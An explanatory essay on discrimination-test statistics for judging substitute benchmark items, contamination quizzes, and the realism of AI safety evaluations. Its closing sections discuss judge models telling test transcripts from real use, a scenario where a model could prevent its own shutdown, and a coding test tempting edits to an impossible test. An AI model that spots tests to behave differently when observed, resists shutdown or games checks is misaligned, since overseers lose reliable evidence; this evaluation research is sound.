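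Paying assessors more may not make them much more accurate. Loucks, Eggett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of monetary reward and food type on accuracy and assessment time*, found that the size of the payment was not a primary factor in untrained panellists' accuracy in triangle tests. People who took longer were more accurate, but slowing everyone down might not improve their answers, because careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

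### Problems that come with reading

Unlike tasting a soda, judging a test question may require knowledge of the subject. A layperson shown three chemistry problems can compare their length and tone, but might miss what a chemist might notice, that two require a calculation and the third only a definition. If lay judges can't find the substitute, the evaluator has learned little about whether the chemistry matches. One solution is to recruit only judges who can solve other problems of the same level.

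The time judges spend on each triangle also matters more than in tasting, because tasters have to put each sample in their mouths, while online judges can click on an answer without reading anything. Suppose attentive judges would get 47% of triangles right, which corresponds to 20% discriminators. If they clicked at random half the time, they would get 40% right, which corresponds to 10% discriminators, and a poor set of substitutes would look twice as good.

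To check whether judges would notice a difference, the evaluator can plant a few triangles in which the substitute is deliberately clumsy. If judges miss those, their failure to find the real substitutes is little evidence that the substitutes match the originals. The evaluator should decide before the test how many planted triangles a judge may miss.

Looking items up can inflate the number of correct identifications. A judge who pastes each question into a search engine may find the leaked originals and identify the substitute by elimination. Supervised sessions without internet access prevent this. Showing the questions as images makes searching less convenient, but judges can still type out a sentence.

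Judges who already know the originals can pick them out from memory, and the people best qualified to judge a well-known AI test are also the most likely to have read it. If judges recognise the originals in one triangle out of ten and guess the rest, they will get 40% right, even if the substitutes are perfect in every other way. This is the same score expected from a panel with 10% discriminators.

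Research on familiar foods only helps a little to predict how much this matters. *Do difference tests predict ecologic consumers' discrimination performance?* compared two tasks in which people tasted variations of a drink they regularly drank. In one task, they compared each sample with a reference the experimenter supplied, and in the other, with their memory of the usual drink. Results on the first task did not predict performance on the second.

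ESN's *What's New?* argues that taste memory is better at detecting novelty than at confirming identity. In its example, consumers often fail to recognize their usual breakfast yogurt but usually notice at once when they are given a different one. Response bias could produce the same pattern, because someone who readily says "different" will be right about changed yogurts and wrong about unchanged ones. The finding also may not apply to test items, because people can remember the exact words of a question in a way that they can't remember a taste.

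The evaluator can ask judges after each triangle whether they had seen any of the questions before, and analyse the triangles containing recognised questions separately. If judges do better than chance only on those triangles, rewriting the substitutes won't help, and the evaluator needs judges who haven't read the original test.

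## Studies that tested whether substitute questions can be told from the originals

In 2024, two teams wrote substitutes for leaked AI tests and asked people to pick them out from the originals. In 2026, a third team asked people whether professors or an AI model had written a set of exam questions. People did little better than chance in all three studies, but the studies vary widely in how large a difference between substitutes and originals they can rule out.

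### GSM1k

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, wanted to measure how much leaks had raised scores on GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. They commissioned a substitute, GSM1k, which contains 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

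Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps and wrote new ones that took the same number. Other annotators then solved every new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed. This and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the originals, and models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 to make the answers in the two sets similar in size.

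In the discrimination test, 19 annotators who had not written any of the problems saw five at a time, four random originals and one new problem, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the new problems differed minimally from the originals, at least to the human eye.

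The annotators gave 263 correct answers, and guessing would give 241 on average. Guessers would get 263 or more about 6% of the time, so the result just misses significance at the 5% level. The extra 22 correct answers suggest that the annotators may have noticed a slight difference, but someone who looked only at the verdict would conclude that they found none.

The size of the difference is more informative. The best estimate of the proportion of discriminators is 2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 5% if the 1,205 answers are independent. GSM1k would have narrowly passed a similarity test with a 5% margin, which allows up to 264 correct answers, but nobody had set a margin in advance. The corresponding limit on d′ is roughly 0.5 if the annotators picked the problem that differed most from the rest, and about 0.15 if they knew how the new problems differed.

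The answers may not be independent, however, because they came from only 19 people. If the annotators shared the work equally, each answered about 63 times. If 15% of people could always spot the new problem and everyone else guessed, a panel of 19 would have a roughly 5% chance of including nobody who could spot it, and all its answers would then be guesses. In this extreme case, the upper limit on p_d for people in general is about 15% instead of 5%.

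The number of attempts equals the number of new problems, which suggests that each new problem appeared once. If so, the result covers the whole set and doesn't depend on a few well-made examples. But every group contained four originals and only one new problem, so the test was poorly suited to detecting whether the new problems covered too few topics.

### Was GSM1k harder?

Some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. To attribute this to overfitting, Zhang and colleagues also had to show that the new GSM1k problems weren't harder.

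Fourteen annotators had 15 minutes to solve as many GSM8K problems as they could, with a reward for each one, and another 15 minutes to do the same with GSM1k. They solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k is slightly easier, but the estimate is rough with only 14 people. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about half a problem (12%) fewer on GSM1k to about one more, so GSM1k could also be harder. Practice could also account for a small gain if the annotators did GSM8K first.

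This check comes closer to testing score equivalence than the odd-one-out test, since it measures performance on the problems instead of their appearance. But it measures how quickly people solve them, and a problem that takes a person longer isn't necessarily one a model gets wrong.

The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. Haimes and colleagues explain that such a result can mislead, because weak models' scores can fail to show a difference among the harder problems. They give the example of a primary school pupil who takes two exams, one covering all of school maths and the other combining the first eight years of school maths with university maths. The pupil might score the same on both, because everything beyond a certain level is equally impossible.

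Better evidence comes from the strongest models of the time, which did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Some, including several Claude models, did slightly better on GSM1k. If the new problems had been much harder for models in general, these scores should have dropped too. This comparison could still miss a small increase in difficulty, which is harder to detect in the scores of a model that gets 95% right than in those of one that gets 60% right. Zhang and colleagues describe the two sets as highly similar but "not identically distributed".

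### Retro-Misconceptions

Haimes and colleagues used a stricter rule for their substitute for part of TruthfulQA. They would call the original and substitute sets "sufficiently indistinguishable" only if each of four tests failed to find a difference at the 5% level.

They used only the questions in TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category that are labeled non-adversarial. TruthfulQA's creators had made the adversarial questions by discarding any that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can put new questions through the same filter.

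In the human test, 23 people recruited through the crowdworking site Prolific each read ten labelled entries from the original set and ten from the new one. Each person then did ten triangle tests, every test containing two originals and one substitute. They were right in 31.3% of the 230 tests, slightly less than the 33.3% expected from guessing. GPT-4o was right 28.0% of the time in a version of the same task.

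The second test used BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the data to label entries as old or new, then tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every entry had been tested once. BERT labelled 53.7% of entries correctly, against 50% for guessing.

The third test compared the entries' meanings. A program converted each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for entries with similar meanings. The researchers measured how alike the entries within each set were and compared this with 10,000 random reshufflings of the two sets. The p-value for the originals was 6.67%, just above the 5% threshold.

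The last test compared scores on both sets for three models whose training data, according to the researchers, ends before TruthfulQA's release. The gaps were 1.3 points for GPT-NeoX-20B, 1.2 for Babbage-002 and 3.3 for Davinci-002, and none was significant. After the substitute questions passed all four tests, the researchers compared the scores of 20 models on the two sets and found that some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions.

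### How much the four tests rule out

The human result corresponds to 72 correct answers out of 230. If the answers are independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of correct answers is about 36.7%, which corresponds to 5% discriminators. If some people always spotted the new entry and the rest guessed, the upper limit on discriminators would rise to about 9%.

The limit on d′ depends heavily on how people chose. If they compared the three entries and picked the one furthest from the others, 36.7% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, a difference that people who knew what to look for would notice fairly often. If they already knew how new entries differed and picked the one that showed that difference most, as in a 3-AFC test, the limit is about 0.1.

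The instructions encouraged the second approach by saying that the labelled examples were there to help people identify patterns. Anyone who found a pattern could then look for it in every triangle. If people took this approach, they had good clues and still found no difference, which is fairly strong evidence of a match. But twenty examples may have been too few to learn from, or people may have settled on the wrong pattern. Someone who wrongly believes that the new questions are longer will do no better than guessing, whatever other differences exist. The safer limit is therefore 0.6.

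BERT's result is compatible with a larger difference between the substitutes and the originals. A binomial test gives the reported p-value of 47.4% only if BERT labelled about 100 entries. With 100 entries, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44% to 63%. A classifier that was right 60% of the time would fail to reach significance in more than half of such experiments. BERT also trained on only about 80 examples in each round, so it may have missed patterns it would have found in a larger set.

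The difficulty check matters most to the claim about inflated scores, but the researchers report wide margins of error for it, ±7.4 points for Babbage-002 and ±8.0 for Davinci-002. The range for Davinci-002 extends to a gap of 11 points, about as large as the 11.1 points of inflation they report for GPT-4. The margin for GPT-NeoX-20B is narrower, at ±2.8, but results from one weak model can't show how difficult the questions are for strong ones.

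As with any difference test, the requirement to pass all four tests is easier to meet with less data. It can also reject good substitutes, since even a perfect set would fail at least one test about 19% of the time if the tests were independent. Similarity tests would at least remove the advantage of collecting less data.

### Revising until the tests pass

Haimes and colleagues expected their first draft to fail and built tools to help them revise it. One highlighted the words BERT used to tell the original entries from the new ones. It often highlighted full stops, so the team counted words and pairs of words instead. Another tool mapped the embeddings, and gaps in the map showed topics that only one set covered. A third showed that the original entries were slightly more alike than the new ones.

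The researchers also list features of TruthfulQA that a substitute should copy. Many questions begin with "What happens if", the United States comes up far more often than any other country, and "I have no comment" is almost always the right answer when it appears. They recommend matching the number of answer options and even including mistakes like those in the original. New entries also must not mention events or discoveries from after the original's release, because these would show that the entries are newer.

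Most of the revisions probably made the sets more alike, but revising and retesting until a draft passes also makes the final pass less informative. Suppose a draft has a flaw that a test with fresh judges would detect 60% of the time, and none of the revisions fixes it. A team that stops at the first pass would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of accepting the flawed set within five drafts.

For the automatic tests, the team used BERT and the same embedding model both to find differences when revising the questions and to decide whether any remained. This is a problem because removing the features those models detect will improve the result even if other differences remain. Haimes and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a set could pass every test but no longer measure whether models repeat common falsehoods.

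A team could avoid most of this by holding back some judges and a different classifier, and using them only once, on the finished set.

Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. BERT could distinguish these from GSM8K problems to a small but statistically significant extent, and the embedding test gave a p-value of 3.02%. The researchers took these results as evidence that their standard is rigorous. However, the 50 problems may not have been typical of the full set, and a p-value of 3.02% is only slightly stronger evidence of a difference than the 6.67% for Retro-Misconceptions, which passed. The classifier result still shows that problems can differ in ways that GSM1k's 19 annotators barely noticed, if at all.

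### What became of the two datasets

Both substitutes are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues had promised to release GSM1k once three independent open-source models reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. Scale AI retired *Math*, its leaderboard based on GSM1k, in January 2025, according to a notice on the leaderboard. The top model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 96.6%, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

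A dataset of the right size is now on the sharing site Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, with files from around March 2025. The researchers had promised an open licence, but the licence field is blank, and *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) treats the problems as not redistributable. Now that the problems are online, they can leak into training data as GSM8K did.

Parts of Retro-Misconceptions went online in January 2024, so its creators vouch for its use only with models whose training data ends before then, which excludes every current frontier model. An earlier version of the paper by Haimes and colleagues announced a substitute called Retro-TruthfulQA, but the later version covers only the Misconceptions category.

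TruthfulQA itself has also changed. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, its creators replaced the multiple-choice format that Retro-Misconceptions had copied, because models could exploit a flaw in it. Scores on the old and new formats were very similar, so the earlier comparisons are probably still sound, but a substitute made today would have to match the new format.

### Game-theory problems by professors and GPT-5

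In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) studied whether an AI model can write exam questions like a professor's. They collected about 150 undergraduate game-theory problems from courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write over 200 more. They gave GPT-5 either a short prompt, of the kind a busy professor might use, or a 277-line prompt with instructions to make its problems pass as human-written.

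To compare the problems' content rather than their prose, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reduce every problem to its essentials and rewrite it in a uniform style. Gemini also wrote all the solutions, including those to the professors' problems. The final collection had 90 problems by professors, 90 from the short prompt and 90 from the long one.

The assessors were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each saw 40 problems one at a time, said whether a person or an AI had written each one, and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. About two-thirds of them also saw the solutions. The task was similar to an "A"–"not A" test, except that the assessors saw no labelled examples first.

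The 67 evaluators were right 50.9% of the time. Individual scores ranged from 30% to 70%, about the range expected if everyone had guessed. Golub and colleagues conclude that no single evaluator can distinguish the two kinds of problem. However, 40 answers per person are too few to reliably identify a moderately skilled evaluator. A significant result requires 26 correct answers out of 40, and an evaluator with a long-run accuracy of 60% would reach that only about 31% of the time.

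The assessors also had a clear response bias. They answered "human" for 56.9% of the professors' problems and 55.0% of GPT-5's. Subtracting the corresponding points on the bell curve gives

d′ = z(0.569) − z(0.550) = 0.17 − 0.13 ≈ 0.05,

with a 95% upper limit of about 0.13. Even at that limit, an assessor who saw one problem of each kind side by side would pick the professor's only 54% of the time. This is a tighter limit than either of the 2024 studies provides when people's strategy is unknown.

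### Whether the pooled answers contain a signal

Golub and colleagues nevertheless report that the 2,680 pooled answers show a significant difference between the human and AI problems. They used a randomisation test, which shuffles the labels "human" and "AI" among the problems thousands of times and counts how often the assessors' answers fit the shuffled labels at least as well as the real ones. The p-value was 0.014. For assessors who saw solutions it was 0.002, and it fell to 0.0006 when the researchers kept only answers given with medium or high confidence. They concluded that the difference lies in what the problems require of a solver.

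These p-values are hard to reconcile with the results for the separate groups. The last column of the table below gives the p-value from an ordinary one-sided test against 50%.

| Answers included | Number | Correct | Reported p | p against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, with solutions | 1,000 | 51.9% | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| Short prompt, with solutions | 760 | 50.3% | 0.488 | 0.46 |
| Long prompt, without solutions | 920 | 50.3% | 0.404 | 0.43 |
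| Both prompts, with solutions | 1,760 | 51.2% | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Long prompt, with and without solutions | 1,920 | 51.1% | 0.140 | 0.17 |
| All answers | 2,680 | 50.9% | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| With solutions, medium or high confidence | 920 | 53.4% | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

Adding the short-prompt group to the long-prompt group with solutions lowers the p-value from 0.105 to 0.002. The short-prompt group scored almost exactly at chance, so adding it should have weakened the evidence.

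The likely cause is the way the researchers shuffled the labels. They count 450 problems in all, which fits if the versions with and without solutions count separately. That makes 180 human problems and 270 by GPT-5, so only 40% of the shuffled labels are "human". But each assessor drew from a pool that was half human, and they answered "human" 56% of the time. Those answers would agree with shuffled labels

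0.56 × 0.40 + 0.44 × 0.60 = 48.8%

of the time. This is exactly the average that Golub and colleagues report for their shuffled labels. Their test therefore seems to have compared 50.9% with 48.8%, when the right comparison was 50%. The groups in which the two kinds of problem were equally numerous, such as the two long-prompt groups together, don't have this problem, and their reported p-values are close to those in the last column.

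The evidence from all the answers together is weak when compared against 50%. The confident answers with solutions are still nominally significant (p = 0.02, though the paper gives 0.012 elsewhere), but they are one of several subgroups the researchers examined. It is plausible that people can learn something from the solutions, and the idea is worth testing again with more assessors.

The two kinds of problem do differ, however, and the better evidence comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that weights each feature of a problem to predict who wrote it. The researchers counted nine features, such as the number of words, equations and sub-questions, and trained the formula on them. On problems not used in training, it was right 70% of the time for the long prompt and 67% for the short one.

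The most consistent clue was the ratio of solution length to problem length, which averaged 2.27 for professors' problems, 1.96 for those from the short prompt and 1.66 for those from the long prompt. Golub and colleagues infer that professors' problems demand more reasoning per word of set-up. The solutions were about equally long, at 293, 312 and 299 words in the same order, while the problems averaged 149, 165 and 188 words. The ratios therefore differ mostly because professors' problems are shorter, and students may not have to reason any more to solve them.

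There is no sign that telling the model to evade detection helped. The long prompt may even have made the problems easier to identify, though the difference between 67% and 70% could easily be due to chance with 180 problems.

### Results below chance

Judges may be able to tell the items apart even when the score is low. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety benchmark that measures whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. About a third of its opening messages come directly from real conversations. Language models rewrote other messages to make bad behaviour more likely, and a filter then removed rewrites that seemed less natural than each of three other messages.

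Seven annotators saw pairs of messages and said which one was real. They picked the real message 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the filter, and 36% of the time when it had failed. Huang and colleagues concluded that the annotators could not tell rewrites from real messages.

But guessers would be right about half the time. With 70 answers, for example, guessing would produce a score as low as 29% in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. The annotators chose the rewrite as the real message 71% of the time, so unless there were very few answers, they must have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Their preference corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, in the direction opposite to the one expected. Perhaps the rewrites were tidier or more emotional than what people actually type.

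This may be enough if the aim is to convince a reader that the messages are real. It doesn't show that the rewrites resemble real messages, and a model might react to whatever the annotators noticed. With enough answers, a two-sided test would detect the problem. Golub and colleagues mention a similar pattern with poetry, where non-expert readers identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time because they tended to mistake AI poems for human ones.

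### Classifiers as assessors

BERT and the nine-feature formula are both classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into groups. A classifier can serve as the assessor in a discrimination test. The evaluator labels each item as an original or a substitute, trains the classifier on part of the collection and uses it to label the rest. If there are as many originals as substitutes, guessing will be right half the time.

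This is in effect an "A"–"not A" test with a classifier as the assessor. The classifier is not affected by fatigue, applies the same standard throughout and can combine faint clues from many items. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 1 if both kinds of error are equally common. Golub's assessors had a d′ of about 0.05 on problems from the same collection, so they could barely tell the two sets apart.

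The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assessors, because the formula was trained on 144 labelled problems at a time and they had none to learn from. But their errors also suggest that they were looking at the wrong things. The assessors mostly mistook AI problems for human ones, while the formula more often made the opposite mistake. If they had used the same clues as the formula, only less precisely, their errors should have followed the same pattern.

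Braun holds that two sets can be compared only if someone who sees just the text of an item can do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. He proposes checking GSM8K against GSM1k with a classifier that uses word fragments, length, punctuation, the proportion of digits, and how predictable the text is to an unrelated language model. If the classifier performs near chance, the matching worked on those features. Otherwise, its weights show which features differ, and any gap in models' scores needs a caveat.

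A difference in when two sets of items were written can be enough to tell them apart. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues, who tested datasets that researchers use to study whether a model has memorised its training data. In several of these datasets, the items from the training data were older than the rest, and a classifier could separate the two groups by topic and style without using the model. Substitutes are always newer than the originals, so they can be identified in the same way. Braun prefers that a test's creators hold back a random part of the items from the start, because only random selection guarantees a match.

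A classifier's raw accuracy is misleading when the two sets differ greatly in size. With 50 GSM1k problems and 1,319 from GSM8K, a program that labeled every problem "GSM8K" would be right 96% of the time. Calculating the accuracy for each set separately and averaging the two corrects for this, and the same program would score 50%.

The significance test also has to account for chance variation in training. The surest way is to shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier from scratch and repeat this many times. In simulations, Braun compared this method with a shortcut that resamples the items but keeps the trained classifier fixed. Both were meant to have a false positive rate of 5%. When there was no real difference to detect, the full method's rate was about 2% and the shortcut's was up to 9%. Braun's classifiers used a model's internal activity instead of text, but the same reasoning applies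 to text classifiers.

The number of items also limits what a classifier test can show. An evaluator with 50 originals and 50 substitutes can recruit another hundred judges, but a classifier has only those 100 items to learn from and be tested on. If it can't tell the two sets apart, that may mean only that this classifier couldn't find the pattern in so few examples.

Classifiers can also guide the choice of which items to keep, as they guided Haimes and colleagues' revisions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses one to address a different problem in TruthfulQA, where a program could partly separate true answers from false ones by superficial features, without knowing any facts. The method removes pairs of answers until a classifier can barely tell the true answers from the false ones. This leaves 476 of 790 pairs, with every topic category still represented. On these pairs, the classifier's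 area under the ROC curve is 0.528 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.557), which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1, or about 0.2 at the upper end of the interval.

Reporting the remaining difference with its interval is more useful than reporting a pass, because readers can decide whether the difference is small enough. The figure applies only to the features this classifier used, and the method chose the pairs to make this classifier do badly, so a different classifier might separate the answers more easily.

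A classifier is a good first check for an evaluator replacing a leaked test. It costs little and can find differences that human judges would miss. But it is just as likely to pick up a harmless punctuation habit as a missing reasoning step, so someone has to check whether the features it relied on affect the scores.

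## When a language model is the judge

A language model can also be the assessor in a discrimination test. It costs little, needs no labelled training set and can read long transcripts without tiring. But if the original items have leaked, they may be in the model's training data.

### Recognising an original from training

Like human judges who already know a test, a model can pick out the originals from memory, and current models are the judges most likely to have seen them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 80% of GSM8K. A model that recognised the originals in the same share of triangle tests and guessed in the rest would be right 87% of the time, even if the substitutes were perfect.

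A high score from a model can therefore mean either that the substitutes look different or that the model has memorized the originals. An evaluator can separate the two by also testing the model on originals that were never published. Suppose the model picks the original over its rewrite 85% of the time for public questions and 60% of the time for unpublished ones. The 60% shows that the rewriting is slightly visible, and most of the 25-point difference probably comes from memorization.

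If there are no unpublished originals, the evaluator can show the same pairs to people who don't know the test. If they score near chance and the model scores higher, memory is a likely cause, but the model may also have detected a difference that people miss. A model score near chance is less ambiguous, because remembering the originals should only help. GPT-4o's 28% in the Retro-Misconceptions triangles suggests that it either didn't remember TruthfulQA's questions or didn't use the memory.

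### Quizzes that test for memory

Some researchers use this effect to find out which texts a model was trained on. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on passages from 165 books. Each question contained one real passage and three paraphrases written by Claude 2.0, and the model had to pick the real one. A model that wasn't trained on a book can only go by style, so the researchers used each model's accuracy on books published from 2023 onwards as a baseline. If a model did much better on an older book, they concluded that the book was probably in its training data.

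Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time on average. On the older books, ChatGPT was right 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%. Ten people who tried the task averaged 34%.

A weakness of comparing old books with new ones is that the two groups can differ in their wording. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined BookMIA, an earlier dataset that supplied many of DE-COP's books. They trained a simple classifier to tell old books from new ones by their words alone, without using the language model under investigation. Its area under the ROC curve was 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published method for detecting training data. They expected DE-COP's collection to have the same flaw but didn't test it.

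DE-COP is better protected than most such methods because it presents each passage alongside paraphrases of it, so knowing that a book is old doesn't reveal which version is real. Old-fashioned prose might still be easier than recent prose to tell from a modern paraphrase. People did better on the recent books, which suggests otherwise, but some of them weren't native speakers and may have struggled with the older English. The model's memory remains the most plausible explanation for most of the gap.

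Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, applied the idea to test items. GPT-4 replaced words in each item with synonyms, keeping the meaning and sentence structure. The model under test then had to pick the original from four versions or answer "none of these". To check the method, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were too recent for either model to have seen. They then gave the models quizzes of 100 items:

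| Items in the quiz that the model had trained on | Originals picked |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 to 87 |
| 50 | 47 to 49 |
| None | 2 to 5 |

The middle row looks almost perfect partly because errors cancel out. In one of those quizzes, GPT-3.5 picked 48 originals. According to the reported error rates, 35 of them were in its training data and the other 13 were not. An evaluator who used this quiz to decide which items to replace would discard 13 clean items and keep 15 leaked ones. The quiz is therefore more useful for estimating how much of a test has leaked than for identifying which items leaked.

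Asking a model to pick out the original also finds much more contamination than asking it to reproduce the text. GPT-4 picked the original for 95% of the items from XSum, a set of news summaries, but could complete only 7% of them when given the beginning. A model may still recognise test items it can't reproduce, so failing to reproduce them doesn't show that it would be a neutral judge.

### Position bias and a model's own writing

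Language models can favour certain positions far more strongly than people do. Golchin and Surdeanu measured GPT-4's preference by first giving it a quiz without any originals. The table shows the model's answers to 100 questions based on AG News, a set of news articles.

| Option B contained | A | B | C | D | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded version | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| A different reworded version | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
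| The original | 6 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4 never chose B, C or D when all the options were reworded, so its 88 choices of B in the last row are strong evidence that it detected something about the originals. If the researchers had put the originals in position A, many of the correct answers could have come from its tendency to choose A. Position also affected how well it identified the originals, with 80 found at C and 75 at D.

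Letting a model answer "none of these" brings back the response bias that forced choice avoids. A cautious model may partly recognise an item and still answer "none of these", which makes the test look less contaminated than it is. DE-COP requires the model to choose one of the passages and presents each question in all 24 possible orders, so a preference for one position can't favour the real passage.

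A model may also be biased because it recognises its own writing. GPT-4 wrote all the reworded versions in the AG News quiz, so the original was the only option it had not written. The trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 models rarely picked originals they hadn't seen, which shows that the rewording wasn't obvious to them, but neither model was judging its own text.

Duarte and colleagues tested this more directly by having ChatGPT write the paraphrases instead of Claude. Claude 2.1's area under the curve for separating old books from new ones fell from 0.948 to 0.884. They suggest that a model may be slightly better at spotting its own text. The evidence is weak because recognising its own paraphrases should have helped Claude with the new books as well as the old ones, and need not have made the two groups easier to separate. The two models' paraphrases may also have differed in quality. An evaluator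 can avoid this possible effect by using a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the substitutes.

### One model is one assessor

Asking one model the same question a thousand times is not equivalent to asking a panel of a thousand judges, because every answer comes from a model with the same training and the same blind spots. The answers vary if random sampling is on and are essentially the same if it is off.

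Changing the order of the options helps cancel position bias but adds little other information. DE-COP might use 30 passages from a book in 24 orders each, which gives 720 answers. A model that has memorized a passage will usually pick it in most of the orders, so those answers are worth closer to 30 independent ones than 720. Duarte and colleagues sensibly average them into a single score per book before comparing books.

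New questions add information only about how this model judges them. An evaluator who wants to know whether readers in general could tell the items apart needs several different judges. Models from different companies are better than repeated calls to one model, although they were trained on much of the same internet text and may make the same mistakes.

Safety testing is an exception, because the evaluator often wants to know about one particular model. If the evaluator is worried that Opus 4.8 will recognise a test and behave differently, Opus 4.8 is the judge that matters. The evaluator needs to sample many scenarios but doesn't need many assessors.

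### The realism win rate

Safety scenarios need a different comparison, because they have to resemble real use more than they have to resemble earlier scenarios.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure this with the realism win rate. They give a judge model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic, which means that the judge got the answer wrong. This is a 2-AFC test, so if *w* is the win rate,

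d′ = √2 × z(1 − w).

A win rate of 0% means the judge always spots the test, and 50% means it can't tell the test from a real item. An evaluator should aim for 50% and no higher. At 80%, the judge is again telling the two apart but mislabeling them, as the EUDAIMONIA annotators did when they mistook rewritten messages for real ones.

Position bias is dangerous because it pushes the result towards 50%. If each kind of transcript came first equally often, a judge that always picked the first one would produce a win rate of exactly 50%, and the scenarios would look perfect. If the judge instead picked the first transcript regardless of content in 40% of pairs and was right 95% of the time in the rest, the win rate would be 23%. It would be 5% if the judge used the content in every pair. Evaluators should show every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes.

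Kissane and colleagues also asked the judge to rate single transcripts from 0 to 10, and it sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests. When they instead hid one test transcript among many real ones, the judge seemed to find it by using features the real ones shared, such as being short, even when these had little to do with realism. Judges in a triangle test can use the same shortcut, but it is harder to use with pairs.

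The main experiment used five coding scenarios in which the tested model had to fix a bug without editing the tests, although one test was impossible to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the auditing model, the tested model and the judge. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditing model invented everything itself and 32.8% when it could borrow instructions, tool descriptions and code from real projects. These rates correspond to d′ values of about 2.4 and 0.6.

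Borrowed real material helped much less in a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and could prevent it, apparently because the situation itself showed that it was a test. The win rate stayed near 0% until the researchers rewrote the scenario. The rewrite raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material then raised it to 19.3%.

### What counts as real use

A win rate also depends on which real transcripts the test items are compared with. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank chats with harmful requests as less realistic. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. A test item with a harmful request may therefore lose to an ordinary coding session because of that request, even if every detail is convincing.

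Including harmful chats in the comparison reduces this problem, but it can also push the win rate above 50%. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 20 coding sessions and 20 chats, half of which involved misuse and half a vulnerable user or unusual situation. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's win rate was already 66%, and a method designed to make the scenarios more realistic raised it to 83%. The d′ between the tests and real use grew from about 0.6 to 1.3, with the tests seeming more realistic than real use. This may be because Haiku found some of the real chats suspicious.

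### Four models and 149 scenarios

The main experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues used 149 of the 181 scenarios that Anthropic released with Petri 2.0. Before each step of a test, the auditing model drafted four actions. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft twice, and the auditing model revised the draft after each critique. The copy then chose the version that seemed most like real use. Another copy of the tested model judged the finished transcripts. The d′ values below come from the formula above.

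| Tested model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, refined | d′, standard Petri | d′, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The improvement is large for all four models, but a large gap remains. Opus 4.8 could still pick out the test in 93% of pairs. A rise of 5 points from 2% is almost as large a change in d′ as a rise of 16 points from 10%. The highest d′ values are imprecise because a win rate reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, which gives a d′ between 3.1 and 3.6.

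A single d′ can also hide differences among scenarios. If the judge could only guess in half of the scenarios and spotted the test 98% of the time in the other half, the average win rate would be 26%, the same as for Sonnet 4.6, and the resulting d′ of 0.9 would be wrong for both halves. An evaluator should report the spread of win rates and look at the worst scenarios separately.

The conversion also assumes that realism is a single scale, which isn't always true. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a second method that ran the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code. In a set of harmless coding tasks with Opus 4.7, transcripts made this way beat real ones 13.6% of the time, and standard Petri's did so 15.8% of the time. On a single scale, the second method's transcripts should then have won about 46% of direct comparisons with Petri's, but they won 59%. The differences are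 small, but the researchers also found that the rankings contradicted each other in 13 of 250 individual cases. One transcript may have the more natural user and the other the more believable software, so which one seems more realistic depends on what the judge compares each with.

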